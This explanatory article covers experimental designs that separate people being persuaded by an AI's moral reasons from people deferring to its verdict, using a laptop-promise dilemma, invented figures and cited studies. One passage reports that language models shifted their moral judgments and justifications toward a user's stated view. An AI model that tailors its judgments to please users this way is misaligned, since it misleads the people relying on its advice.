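# Reasons-only and verdict-only conditions: testing whether people are persuaded by an AI's moral arguments or defer to its conclusions

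## Why agreement with an AI's moral verdict can mean two things

People can now put moral questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, and the answers can change their minds. To find out why, researchers show some participants only the considerations an artificial intelligence (AI) offers (the reasons-only condition) and others only its conclusion (the verdict-only condition), then compare the groups' resulting views. People who find the considerations convincing should come to agree without seeing the conclusion, while the conclusion alone should be enough for people who take the AI's word.

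A woman promises to sell her old laptop to her uncle for $200, then discovers that an online buyer will pay $300. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave participants in the UK this dilemma and several others, along with four sentences of advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants read advice that favoured selling to the uncle, and others read advice that favoured taking the higher offer. According to the latter, $300 was a fair market price that had not been evident before, the extra $100 could pay for useful things, and the uncle would probably understand.

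Suppose two people who started out on the uncle's side read that advice. Ruth had pictured the uncle as hurt. When she reads that he would probably understand, she thinks of her own uncle, decides he would laugh and tell her to take the money, and changes her mind. Colin skims the four sentences, sees that the AI recommends selling at $300, assumes it judges these things better than he does, and changes his mind too. Both now answer that the seller should take the $300. A researcher who records only that answer can't tell that they changed their minds for different reasons.

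### Verdict, reasons and deference

An AI's *verdict* is its conclusion about what is right or what someone should do, apart from any support for it. Here the verdict is "sell to the online buyer". Its *reasons* are the considerations it offers as bearing on the question, apart from its conclusion. Here they are the market price, the use of the extra $100, and the uncle's likely reaction. A reason in this sense can be a bad one. Landes and colleagues also gave some participants the deliberately absurd argument that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that counts as a reason too.

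*Deference* means giving a verdict weight because the advisor holds it, beyond what one's own assessment of the reasons supports. Colin defers. Deference can be reasonable. In an example from Landes and colleagues, a physicist tells a class that there are more than four phases of matter, and the students believe it without checking because she seems to know.

Deference also comes in degrees. In another example from Landes and colleagues, a friend tells you not to buy an expensive downhill mountain bike, reminding you that you only want it for a flat, paved, five-mile ride to work. You can see for yourself that the bike would be slow and uncomfortable. You may also trust this friend enough that her opposition is itself a reason not to buy it. Some philosophers use "deference" only when another person's say-so overrides everything else. Landes and colleagues use it more loosely, for cases where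 the say-so carries considerable weight. The definition above is looser still, since it includes any extra weight given to the say-so.

The mixed case is hard to study. Landes and colleagues had participants answer on a slider, scored from −50 (take the money) to 50 (keep the promise). Suppose a reader starts at 25. The AI's reasons alone would bring her down to 15, and learning its verdict as well brings her to 5, so half of her 20-point move is deference. But she reads all the advice at once and reports only her final answer, 5. The researchers can't observe the 15, and she may not know it herself.

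A third reader, Joan, reads the four sentences without weighing any of them. She notices how fluent and well organised they are, and concludes that an AI that argues like this probably knows what it is talking about. This adds a complication, because Joan takes the AI's word but needs to see its reasons to do so. In *Experts*, a paper about how laypeople can choose between rival experts, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguishes a hearer who accepts a conclusion because she can see that the premises are true and support it from one who infers, from how well the expert argues, that the expert is probably right. Goldman was asking what justifies a belief, whereas an experiment tests what causes it, but the same distinction applies.

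### The four conditions

Asking people why they agree with an AI's verdict gives researchers little evidence of the actual reason. In one experiment, Landes and colleagues found that participants who read good reasons reported more rethinking than those who read a bare recommendation, but found no difference in how far the two groups' judgments moved.

The alternative is to control what people see. A researcher assigns each participant at random to one of four conditions, and everybody reads the same question:

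> You have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200. Before he collects it, you find a buyer online who will pay $300. What should you do?

What comes next depends on the condition.

| Condition | What participants read after the question |
|---|---|
| Question-only | Nothing from the AI. |
| Reasons-only | "Online buyers will pay $300 for this laptop, and neither of you knew that when you settled on $200. An extra $100 could go towards a course or a newer machine. Your uncle may well understand if you explain about the other offer." |
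| Verdict-only | "I recommend that you sell the laptop to the online buyer. The item is an old laptop that belongs to you. Your uncle offered $200 for it and you accepted. Since then, a buyer on the internet has offered $300." |
| Full-advice | "I recommend that you sell the laptop to the online buyer. Online buyers will pay $300 for it, and neither of you knew that when you settled on $200. An extra $100 could go towards a course or a newer machine. Your uncle may well understand if you explain about the other offer." |

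Everything after the first sentence of the verdict-only text is *filler text*, neutral wording that makes the text roughly as long as the full advice. It repeats facts from the question and adds no consideration on either side. Without it, the full advice would be both longer and better supported, and if it proved more persuasive, a researcher could not tell whether the length or the support was responsible. The sample follows a text that Landes and colleagues used, in which GPT-4o recommended selling for more money and then restated the details of the dilemma in flat language.

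The question-only group shows what people think when they hear nothing from the AI. Without that group, a researcher could mistake people who would have taken the $300 anyway for people who had changed their minds.

Ruth, Colin and Joan would behave differently across these conditions. Ruth changes her mind whenever she reads that the uncle may understand, so she ends up at $300 in the reasons-only and full-advice conditions but doesn't change her answer in the verdict-only condition. Colin ends up at $300 whenever he sees the recommendation, with or without reasons. Joan may move only in the full-advice condition, because the reasons-only text contains no verdict to trust and the verdict-only text contains no sign of competence that would lead her to trust it. A researcher who ran only the full-advice condition could not tell the three apart, and that condition roughly matches how a chatbot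 answers when someone asks it for advice.

Real participants each see only one condition, so the researcher can't tell whether a particular person is a Ruth or a Colin. The researcher can compare group averages to learn how much of the group's change in opinion depends on the verdict and how much happens without it. This comparison works only if the reasons-only text keeps the verdict hidden. All three considerations in the sample favour the sale, so a Colin who notices this can infer the AI's verdict and defer to it anyway.

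### Questions without an answer key

The difference between Ruth and Colin matters more for the laptop question than it would for a sum, because the laptop question has no answer key. With sums, a researcher could check the AI's answers, establish that it adds correctly, and conclude that copying from it is a decent way to get sums right.

The dilemma comes from a set of 40 everyday moral conflicts in *Decision-making in everyday moral conflict situations* (Singer, Kreuzpointner and colleagues, 2019), each with an altruistic and an egoistic option. In one, a cashier hands you too much change, and you return it or keep it. In another, a man wants to buy your car for cash, and you mention the failing radiator or keep quiet. Singer and colleagues dropped situations in which at least 80 per cent or at most 20 per cent of an initial group of 50 volunteers chose altruistically. In the final set,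 people chose the altruistic option about 60 per cent of the time. A separate group of 50 judged the options altruistic or egoistic as intended.

None of this establishes which option is right. Many people would say that the promise should be kept and the uncle should get the laptop, and they may be correct. But that is a moral judgment, which is the kind of thing the experiment measures, so a researcher cannot use it as a neutral standard the way she could use a calculator to check arithmetic.

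Researchers often rely on people's opinions of an AI's moral answers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to rate the quality of moral evaluations written by people or by GPT-4, without identifying the source of each. Researchers can then use such ratings to make claims about the AI's competence. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), participants perceived GPT-4's advice as highly useful and of expert quality. The paper's discussion treats the results as confirming that AI can give expert-quality ethical advice, leaving whether people will trust it as the main open question.

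Those participants may well have assessed the advice carefully, but their approval alone does not show whether they did. Hiding the source, as Aharoni and colleagues did, stops people from favouring or marking down an answer because they know an AI wrote it, but a confident verdict can still sway them even when they don't know who gave it. Their guesses about the source may matter too. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants agreed more with moral justifications they believed to be human, regardless of who had actually produced them. This could be partly because people guess "human" when they like what they read. But if believing a justification is human makes people any more likely to agree with it, then agreement does not measure only how good the reasons are.

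Ruth's agreement is therefore better evidence than Colin's that the AI judged well. Ruth checked one of the AI's considerations against what she knows about uncles, and she might have noticed if it had been silly, whereas Colin would have agreed regardless. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. An outsider who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more about whether it is true from hearing that a thousand followers share it. On Goldman's account, another person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the opinion is true than when it is false. Someone who listens to the reasons and looks for objections can meet that condition, at least partly. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle holds in general, but it is hard to see Colin's agreement as a second opinion. Treating agreement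 copied from an AI's verdict as independent confirmation counts the AI's judgment twice.

### Routes to persuasion, and moral testimony

The psychologists Petty and Cacioppo (1986) draw a related distinction in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* between two routes by which a message can change someone's attitude. On the central route, a person thinks carefully about the merits of the arguments and relates them to what she already knows. On the peripheral route, she barely examines the arguments and is swayed by a simple cue, such as an attractive or expert source. Petty and Cacioppo compare this to a student who hasn't studied for an exam and relies on rules of thumb, such as that "a" is seldom the correct answer. The routes are the two ends of a continuum, and a person's place on it depends on her motivation and ability to think the issue through. The more closely she examines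 the arguments, the less the cues matter. Petty and Cacioppo also hold that attitude changes from the central route last longer, stand up better to counterarguments and predict behaviour better.

Ruth took the central route and Colin the peripheral one, though the peripheral route only loosely matches deference. Theme music in a commercial can improve people's opinion of a political candidate without their deferring to anyone. Deference can also take effort. Someone might think hard about whether an AI is trustworthy, but on Petty and Cacioppo's account she would still be on the peripheral route, because she isn't thinking about the merits of the issue. Their account also covers Joan, because they list the number of arguments among the cues. A cigarette advertisement with twenty reasons to buy the brand might briefly impress a teenage non-smoker just because there are so many. Kruglanski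 and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the division into two routes, but weighing the reasons would differ from taking the AI's word even if the same mental process lay behind both.

Philosophers approach this question through testimony, their term for learning something from another person's say-so. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral claim made without supporting reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals", pure moral testimony. A verdict-only text is pure moral testimony from an AI. Hills contrasts trusting such a claim with moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong. For her, this involves being able to follow someone else's explanation, give one in your own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, identify the reasons for the conclusion, and do both of the last two in similar but not identical cases. Philosophers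 dispute whether there is anything wrong with trusting pure moral testimony, but hardly anyone objects to taking advice that you assess critically for yourself.

Suppose the seller had promised the laptop to a colleague instead, and the colleague had already turned down another machine because of the promise. Ruth can reason about this case herself, because she was persuaded by the thought that the uncle would not mind, and this colleague plainly would. Colin has to ask the AI again. Even so, Ruth may lack understanding in Hills's sense, because nobody can understand why taking the $300 is right unless it *is* right. A reasons-only condition can show that considerations convinced people, but not whether those considerations were good, since the experiment has no answer key for that either.

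## Choosing the conditions and the comparisons between them

The four conditions form a 2 × 2 design that varies whether participants see the AI's reasons and whether they see its verdict. For each group, the researcher records the share of participants whose answer matches the AI's verdict. This includes the question-only group, which sees neither the reasons nor the verdict. If the AI recommends selling the laptop to the online buyer, anyone in that group who would do so counts as agreeing.

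In an invented example, the share of participants who agree is 40 per cent in the question-only condition (Q), 55 per cent in reasons-only (R), 65 per cent in verdict-only (V) and 68 per cent in full-advice (F). The researcher can make five comparisons between these shares.

| Comparison | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons alone | R − Q | 55 − 40 = 15 points |
| Verdict alone | V − Q | 65 − 40 = 25 points |
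| Verdict added to reasons | F − R | 68 − 55 = 13 points |
| Reasons added to verdict | F − V | 68 − 65 = 3 points |
| Interaction | F − R − V + Q | 68 − 55 − 65 + 40 = −12 points |

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of the reasons changes when people also see the verdict. Here that effect drops by 12 points, from 15 to 3. The effect of the verdict drops by the same 12 points, from 25 to 13, when people also see the reasons. The two changes always match because they come from the same formula. If the interaction were zero, the effect of the full advice would equal the sum of the separate effects, and if it were positive, the effect would be larger. A sample of people like Joan would produce a positive interaction, because she trusts the verdict only after seeing how well the AI argues for it.

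Which comparison matters most depends on what the researcher wants to know. F − R measures verdict dependence, the 13 people in 100 who agree only if they see the verdict as well as the reasons. R − Q matters to someone designing a chatbot that lays out considerations without giving a verdict. F − V matters to someone whose chatbot always gives a verdict and who wants to know whether adding reasons would change anything. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) similarly separates the value of an explanation by itself from the effect of giving it to people who already have the AI's prediction. But it measures value as better performance on a task with a correct answer, and the laptop question has no correct answer.

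None of the comparisons measures deference perfectly. V − Q can be too large because it can include people who reasoned their way to the answer. Someone who reads only "sell it to the online buyer" may wonder why, think of the uncle's easy-going nature herself, and agree for that reason. This is less of a problem for F − R, because both groups have already read the AI's reasons, but verdict leakage makes F − R too small.

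### Why there is no single share due to deference

In the example, full advice raises agreement by 28 points, from 40 to 68 per cent. The verdict's share of that rise depends on whether the researcher counts the reasons or the verdict first, and the data provide no basis for preferring either order. If she counts the reasons first, they account for 15 points and the verdict for the other 13, or 46 per cent of the total. If she counts the verdict first, it accounts for 25 points, or 89 per cent.

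To see why, suppose that Ruth needs to read the reasons to change her mind, Colin needs the verdict, Joan needs both, and Miriam needs only one of the two, no matter which. If we ignore anyone whom the AI's text drives away, the invented figures would fit a sample with 3 Ruths, 13 Colins, 12 Miriams and no Joans per 100 people. Counting the reasons first credits all 12 Miriams to the reasons, while counting the verdict first credits them all to the verdict. Since either would have been enough for Miriam, there is no fact about which one really persuaded her.

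The figures would also fit a sample with no Ruths, 10 Colins, 15 Miriams and 3 Joans. The interaction gives only the number of Joans minus the number of Miriams, so the researcher can't work out how many there are of each.

Joan raises a similar problem. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Lewontin describes two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, you can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thinks it absurd to divide the credit by the volume of each material. Joan's agreement is like the second wall, because we can't divide the credit for it by measuring each contribution separately.

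A researcher who still wants one number for each component can average over the two orders. The verdict gets (25 + 13) / 2 = 19 points and the reasons get (15 + 3) / 2 = 9, which add up to 28. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of cooperation. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) applies it to climate models, where the effect of changing one factor also depends on which others have already changed. Jansma shows that averaging over all the orders gives the same result as dividing each interaction equally among the factors involved. In the laptop example, this means subtracting 6 points, half of the 12-point overlap, from both the verdict's 25 and the reasons' 15.

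The average treats the reasons and the verdict alike, but adding the verdict doesn't raise agreement by 19 points in any of the four conditions, and splitting the Miriams equally is only a convention. Dividing 19 by 28 to report that "68 per cent of the AI's influence was deference" would therefore be misleading. Reporting all four shares lets readers calculate whichever comparison they need.

Some of the 12-point overlap also arises because the verdict leaves fewer people to persuade. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for epidemiologists, explains that researchers can measure an interaction by subtracting or by dividing, and that neither method points to a particular mechanism. In the example, 60 people in 100 initially disagree with the AI, and the reasons alone persuade 15 of them, or a quarter. After the verdict alone, 35 still disagree.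 If the reasons also persuaded a quarter of those 35, they would add about 9 points instead of 15. They add only 3, which suggests some real overlap, but having fewer people left to persuade accounts for about half of the shortfall.

All these numbers also depend on the particular text. If the text gave the sentient laptops as a reason instead of the uncle's likely reaction, the effect of the reasons would shrink or even reverse, although participants would be no more inclined to defer than before. Lewontin makes the same point about genes and environment, where the apparent contribution of each depends on how much the other varies in the population.

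### What a missing condition costs

Four groups cost more than two or three, and several experiments omit the reasons-only group. In their third experiment, Landes and colleagues measured F − V and found no significant difference between good reasons and a bare recommendation. They concluded that participants had not been persuaded by appreciating the reasons for themselves. But in the invented example, F − V is only 3 points even though the reasons alone persuade 15 people in 100, because the verdict has already persuaded most of those people. The experiment in *Justification optional*, which had 1,269 participants, also compared reasoned with unreasoned advice and found that people accepted both equally readily. There too, the reasons might have persuaded people if they had appeared alone.

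Adding a question-only group helps, but it doesn't solve this problem. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes an experiment with 18 moral dilemmas and four groups: control, human influence, AI influence, and AI influence with reasoning. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) similarly compares no AI, a prediction, and a prediction with an explanation. With these groups, a researcher can measure the effect of the verdict alone and then the added effect of the reasons, but not the effect of the reasons alone and then the added effect of the verdict. If the two effects overlap, as in the invented example, measuring the verdict first attributes the whole overlap to it.

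In the experiment in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), participants judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Two other groups didn't see the prediction, and saw either the same evidence or the evidence for all three prices. No group saw the prediction alone or worked without the AI, so F − R is the only one of the five comparisons that can be made. A fifth group in the laptop study could similarly read considerations for both the uncle and the online buyer, which would make the verdict harder to guess. But the extra considerations would also make people more likely to favour the uncle, so this group can't replace the reasons-only group.

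Without the question-only group, the researcher can calculate only F − R and F − V. Without the full-advice group, she can calculate only R − Q and V − Q, and she misses people like Joan.

A study can include all four combinations of reasons and verdict. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked participants to predict how many people would find a Wikipedia comment toxic. They varied whether participants saw a model's prediction and whether they saw highlights on the words behind it, with 80 people in each condition. Participants agreed with the model 43.2 per cent of the time with neither, 43.6 per cent with the highlights alone, 53.5 per cent with the prediction alone and 53.3 per cent with both. The prediction added 10.3 points without the highlights and 9.7 points with them, so it is reasonable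 to attribute nearly all of the increase to the prediction. But a highlighted insult contains much less reasoning than an argument about a promise, so this result is a poor guide to how moral reasons would affect people.

### Randomising the advised side

In the invented example, the AI always recommends the online buyer. If reading any text about the laptop makes people dwell on the money, and this alone leads some of them to choose the $300, a researcher who used only this recommendation would mistake the effect for persuasion. She can avoid this by having the AI favor the uncle for a random half of the participants in each advice condition and the buyer for the other half. The effect then raises agreement with the AI in one half and lowers it in the other, so it largely cancels out when she averages the two halves.

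Landes and colleagues did this in their second experiment, asking participants for their answers before and after the advice. Among those whose chatbot had earlier given useful advice, answers moved about 6 points towards the altruistic option after altruistic advice, and about 18 points the other way after egoistic advice, on a 100-point scale. If the experiment had included only egoistic advice, the researchers would have attributed all 18 points to it. The 24-point gap between the two groups is safer evidence, and half of it, 12 points, is the average effect of the advice in either direction. The shift after egoistic advice may have been larger because answers generally drifted towards self-interest, or because most participants started out on the altruistic side and had more room to move the other way.

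Landes and colleagues used only egoistic advice in their third experiment because it had produced the larger effects. A general drift can't explain all the results, because participants who read the absurd reasons moved about 7 points towards the altruistic option. But it could have contributed to the movement in the other two groups.

Choosing the unpopular side on purpose creates another problem, because random answers can look like persuasion. The design in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* used answers that mostly opposed the participants' moral views. Suppose 20 per cent of people agree with such an answer at the start, and then one person in five gets bored and picks between two options at random. Agreement rises to 26 per cent without anyone being persuaded.

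If the AI's side is randomised, the researcher no longer needs the question-only group to find the baseline agreement averaged across the two verdicts, because it is always 50 per cent. For example, if 40 per cent of that group would sell to the buyer, the other 60 per cent would sell to the uncle, and the average is 50. The researcher still needs the group to measure how far the advice moves people on each side, because an AI might easily persuade people to keep a promise but struggle to persuade them to break one.

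Two groups can agree with the AI equally often but about different things. Suppose the reasons-only group agrees with the AI 80 per cent of the time about the laptop and 30 per cent of the time about the car with the failing radiator, while the verdict-only group does the reverse, so that both average 55 per cent. In a real case of this kind, Carton and colleagues found that the highlights barely changed how often people agreed with the model, but the share of answers that underrated a comment's toxicity rose from 27.6 to 35.3 per cent, and the share that overrated it fell from 17.9 to 13.3 per cent. Researchers should therefore compare the conditions on each dilemma before averaging.

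This can happen within a single dilemma too. Comparing separate groups shows only the net change in agreement. If full advice produces 3 points more agreement than the verdict alone, the reasons may have won over 3 people in 100, or they may have won over 13 and put off 10 who would have followed a bare recommendation but found the argument about the extra $100 crass.

### Asking the same person at each step

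The alternative is *stepwise disclosure*, in which each participant answers the question alone, again after reading the AI's reasons, and a third time after learning its verdict. The researcher would then have all three answers from the reader who moved from 25 to 15 to 5 on the slider, and could distinguish her from someone who moved all 20 points after learning the verdict. This design would also need fewer participants, since each person serves as their own baseline.

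But people may behave differently because they have already answered. Someone who has just said she would keep a promise may not want to change her answer a minute later. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) gives this as a drawback of asking for people's own decisions immediately before showing them the AI's. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI.

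The effect may not appear everywhere. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), people guessed ages from photographs. Those who guessed before seeing the model's prediction were off by 8.5 years on average in their final answers, compared with 8.4 for those who saw it immediately. This similarity is only mildly reassuring, because people can be equally accurate while following the model to different degrees. People can also abandon a guess about a stranger's age more easily than a moral view, such as one about keeping promises.

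Asking the same question repeatedly could also inflate the effect. A participant who sees the same slider for the third time may assume that the researcher expects it to move, and move it for that reason. To measure this, the researcher could have another group answer three times with nothing new to read in between.

If everyone sees the reasons before the verdict, the researcher can measure R − Q and F − R, which are 15 and 13 points in the invented example, but not the 25 points that the verdict alone would have added. Showing half the participants the verdict first would measure that effect, although people may read the reasons less carefully once they know the AI's verdict. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside an AI's explanation, and 87 per cent of the participants who could have seen it missed it. In every one of those cases, the AI had just agreed with the participant's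 own answer. The researchers later thought they had hidden the instruction too well, but people may also skim an argument for something they already believe.

Putting time between the answers may help. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, participants completed every task alone, then repeated them all in random order with the AI's help. Landes and colleagues asked for the first answer among five unrelated dilemmas, then had participants talk to the chatbot about other problems before returning to the original dilemma.

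Separate groups are the better choice for the main test, because no earlier answer can distort the one being measured. A researcher who also wants to measure how individuals' answers change can ask a random half of each group for an answer beforehand. If that half agrees with the AI less often than the other half, the early question has probably made people stick to their first answers.

### Two checks that go beyond agreement

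Agreement with one verdict is weak evidence of what someone has taken from the advice. A *transfer case* is a new question that participants answer without the AI, in which the reason that mattered most in the original is either present or removed. Suppose that reason in the laptop dilemma is the uncle's probable understanding. Participants then read about a man who has promised to sell his bicycle to a neighbour for $150 and gets an offer of $220. Half of them, chosen at random, learn that the neighbour is interested in another bicycle and wouldn't mind losing this one. The others learn that she has already sold her old bicycle because of the promise.

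People whom the AI's reason convinced should take the higher offer more often in the first version than in the second. Many people would do so without any advice, so the researcher has to compare the gap between the versions with the same gap in the question-only group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 per cent of the question-only group take the higher offer when the neighbour wouldn't mind and 30 per cent when she would, a gap of 20 points. If the reasons-only figures are 65 and 30 per cent, a gap of 35 points, the AI's reasons have made people 15 points more sensitive to the neighbour's situation. Colin, who has learned only that the AI favours the higher offer, might take it in both versions. If others in his group did the same, both percentages would rise and the gap would stay at 20 points.

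A wider gap is good evidence that people are using the consideration, but they may still have taken the AI's word that it matters. In that case, they would be deferring to the AI about a reason instead of a verdict.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) offers a precedent from research on learning. Its nutrition experiments measured learning as the change from a test participants took beforehand. One experiment gave people an explanation, such as a statement that avocados contain a lot of fat, without recommending a choice. Nutrition questions have correct answers, so the researchers could score what people had learned. With moral questions, researchers have to check whether answers change when the relevant reason changes.

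The other check is a *retraction*. After participants answer, the researcher tells them that a random draw decided which option the AI would recommend, and asks the question again. This is true if she has randomised the advised side. Colin now has no reason to trust the verdict, but Ruth still has her thought about her uncle. If everyone responded perfectly to the retraction, agreement in the invented example would fall from 65 to 40 per cent in the verdict-only condition and from 68 to 55 per cent in the full-advice condition.

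People often don't fully give up a belief when they learn that its basis was false, which psychologists call belief perseverance. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave students false feedback about how well they had done on an unfamiliar task, then told them that the results had been random and fixed in advance. The students' impressions of their own ability could persist even then. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, people spontaneously come up with explanations for what they have heard, and those explanations remain after the original claim is retracted. Colin might have told himself that his uncle can easily find another laptop. He still has that thought after he learns about the random draw, so he may keep favouring the sale even though none of the AI's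 reasons persuaded him.

Other retractions have worked well. In *Unringing the bell*, 52 per cent of participants believed in a false event from their past before the researchers debriefed them, 6.8 per cent did immediately afterwards, and 8 per cent did three days later. *Debriefing works* reports that belief in fake news stories was lower a week after a detailed debriefing. But those participants learned that the stories were false. Learning that a random draw picked the AI's recommendation doesn't show someone that selling at $300 is wrong, so she has less reason to give up the view. Her position is more like that of Ross and colleagues' students, whose random feedback was no evidence of their ability.

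The verdict-only group helps to measure the problem. Its members never read the AI's reasons, so if their agreement settles at 48 per cent after the retraction instead of returning to 40, the extra 8 points can't come from those reasons. The researcher should also retract the advice in the reasons-only condition, because Ruth may reasonably trust the reasons less once she learns that a random draw decided which side they supported. Some participants should answer a second time without hearing about the draw, to show how much answers change just because someone asks again.

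Landes and colleagues used neither a transfer case nor a retraction in their three experiments on AI moral advice. A study that includes both should put the transfer case first, because people who have just learned that the recommendation was random may approach the bicycle question differently.

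## Writing the texts: removing the conclusion and removing the reasons

All of these comparisons depend on separating the AI's verdict from its reasons. If the reasons-only text gives away the verdict, Colin can still defer to it, and if the verdict-only text includes a reason, Ruth may find it convincing. The researcher therefore has to check with readers that each text leaves out what it should.

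### Taking out the verdict

She begins by asking the AI the laptop question and keeping its full answer. How she asks can affect the answer. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked one of four leading models about a moral dilemma and raised considerations on both sides. Swapping the order of the considerations changed the model's judgment in 13 to 22 per cent of cases. When the user stated a view, the models' judgments moved towards it by up to 6.5 per cent on average, and the models also adjusted their justifications to suit it. So the researcher should not hint at her own view, and should ask several times in different wordings to check that the answer she edits is typical.

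Next she separates the conclusion from the reasons. Deleting a sentence that begins "I recommend" may not be enough to remove the conclusion. Landes and colleagues obtained advice from GPT-4o that has no such sentence but is still clearly in favor of selling at $300.

| GPT-4o's wording | What gives the verdict away | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| "a fair market opportunity that wasn't evident before" | "Opportunity" implies that the offer is worth taking. | Online buyers will pay $300 for this laptop, and neither of you knew that when you settled on $200. |
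| "it makes sense to maximize the value of your asset" | This is a recommendation. | (deleted) |
| "an additional $100, which could be used for future tech upgrades" | Nothing in the wording. | An extra $100 could go towards a course or a newer machine. |
| "your uncle will likely understand your decision as a smart financial move" | "Your decision" assumes the sale, and "smart" praises it. | Your uncle may well understand if you explain about the other offer. |

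A useful rule is to keep a claim only if someone who would choose the other option could accept it. A person who would keep the promise can agree that online buyers pay $300, but not that selling to them is smart. The rule is harder to apply to words that both describe and condemn. "Selling to someone else would betray your uncle" contains a verdict, but changing it to "your uncle is relying on your promise" may remove what would have persuaded people. It helps if two people edit the answer separately and compare what they deleted.

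The edited reasons should then appear word for word in the full-advice text, after the recommendation. If the researcher used GPT-4o's original wording in that text, the difference between full advice and reasons alone would include the effect of words like "smart". The drawback of editing is that her participants read something plainer than a real chatbot's answer. An extra group that reads the original would show whether the editing made the advice less persuasive.

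### Measuring verdict leakage

*Verdict leakage* is the extent to which readers of a reasons-only text can tell what the AI concluded. To measure it, the researcher shows the question and the text to people outside the main study and asks them which option the AI recommended. She can't rely on her own impression because she already knows the verdict. Asking the main participants before they give their own answers would prompt them to think about the AI's verdict.

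The readers have to guess the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and people can easily confuse the two. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had people predict a model's answers to follow-up questions, and instructed them to predict the robot's answer rather than state their own belief.

Another group should guess the AI's recommendation from the question alone, because people already have expectations about what it will be. Suppose 40 per cent of this group guess the online buyer. Among people who read the three considerations for the sale, 92 per cent guess the buyer, a leakage of 52 percentage points. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because if the AI had recommended the uncle, 60 per cent of people would have guessed correctly without reading any advice.

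Readers should also mark whatever revealed the verdict. If they mark the word "smart", the researcher can delete it, but rewording won't help if they explain that all three points favour the sale.

Leakage makes deference look like persuasion by reasons. Suppose that adding the verdict to the reasons would raise agreement by 13 points if nobody had already guessed it. If half of the reasons-only group guess the verdict and respond as if the AI had stated it, their guesses raise the group's agreement by 6.5 points. Adding the verdict then appears to raise agreement by only 6.5 points, and the researcher wrongly credits the 6.5 points from guessing to the reasons. The real error may be smaller, since people may give less weight to a verdict they have only guessed.

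### One-sided and two-sided lists

A list of three points for the sale and none for the uncle reveals the verdict, however neutrally the researcher words it. She could add three points for the uncle so that readers can't infer the verdict by counting: he is relying on the promise, he may trust the seller less afterwards, and he may have stopped looking for another laptop. She should also randomise which side comes first, because readers may assume the AI favours the side it presents first or last.

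But the AI's reasoning presumably didn't give the two sides equal weight. If it recommends the sale, its reasoning may be that the extra $100 matters more than the uncle's brief disappointment, and a bare list leaves that comparison out. If the comparison would have convinced Ruth, the researcher has removed the most persuasive part of the reasoning. The considerations may also move people in opposite directions and cancel out, so that average agreement barely changes even though everyone has thought hard about them.

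People may also get little from a two-sided list. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports a test of an AI that offers evidence about the options instead of recommending one. This approach did not improve people's decisions compared with no AI or other kinds of AI support. The test measured how well people performed, not whether they agreed with the AI, so it only suggests what might happen with moral advice.

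Putting the weights back into the reasons lets readers infer the verdict again. GPT-4o's advice for keeping the promise described trust and integrity as "values that transcend any monetary gain", which leaves little doubt about its verdict. Numerical weights can also reveal the conclusion. In *From Evidence to Decision*, anyone who compared the weights of the evidence for the three house prices could probably have worked out the hidden prediction.

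Better wording can't solve this, because if the AI's considerations and their weights support its verdict, a reader who follows them can tell what the verdict is. The researcher can run both versions and treat the results as a rough range. The one-sided list probably makes the effect of the reasons look too large, because some people guess the verdict and defer to it. The two-sided list probably makes the effect look too small, because it omits the weights and adds arguments for the other side.

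Researchers could also have the AI argue for a randomly chosen side and tell participants that the side was chosen at random. Participants then can't infer from a one-sided list what the AI would recommend, so Colin has no verdict to defer to. But Ruth may read the list as she would a lawyer's speech and dismiss points that she would have accepted from an adviser.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

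Computer scientists encountered a similar problem when they tried to measure how well language models explain their answers. One test of an explanation is whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer, but an explanation that just repeats the answer would pass easily. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and a task about how two sentences are logically related. For each item, an observer predicts the model's answer in three ways:

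1. From the question alone.
2. From the question and the explanation. A correct prediction scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, so subtracting the score for the question alone gives the effect of the explanation, which can be 1, 0 or −1.
3. From the explanation alone. If this prediction is correct, the explanation counts as leaking.

The researchers average the effects separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average those two results. For example, suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 20 don't leak and raise it by 4 points. The ordinary average is 16.8 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is (20 + 4) / 2 = 12 points, because the two groups get equal weight regardless of their size.

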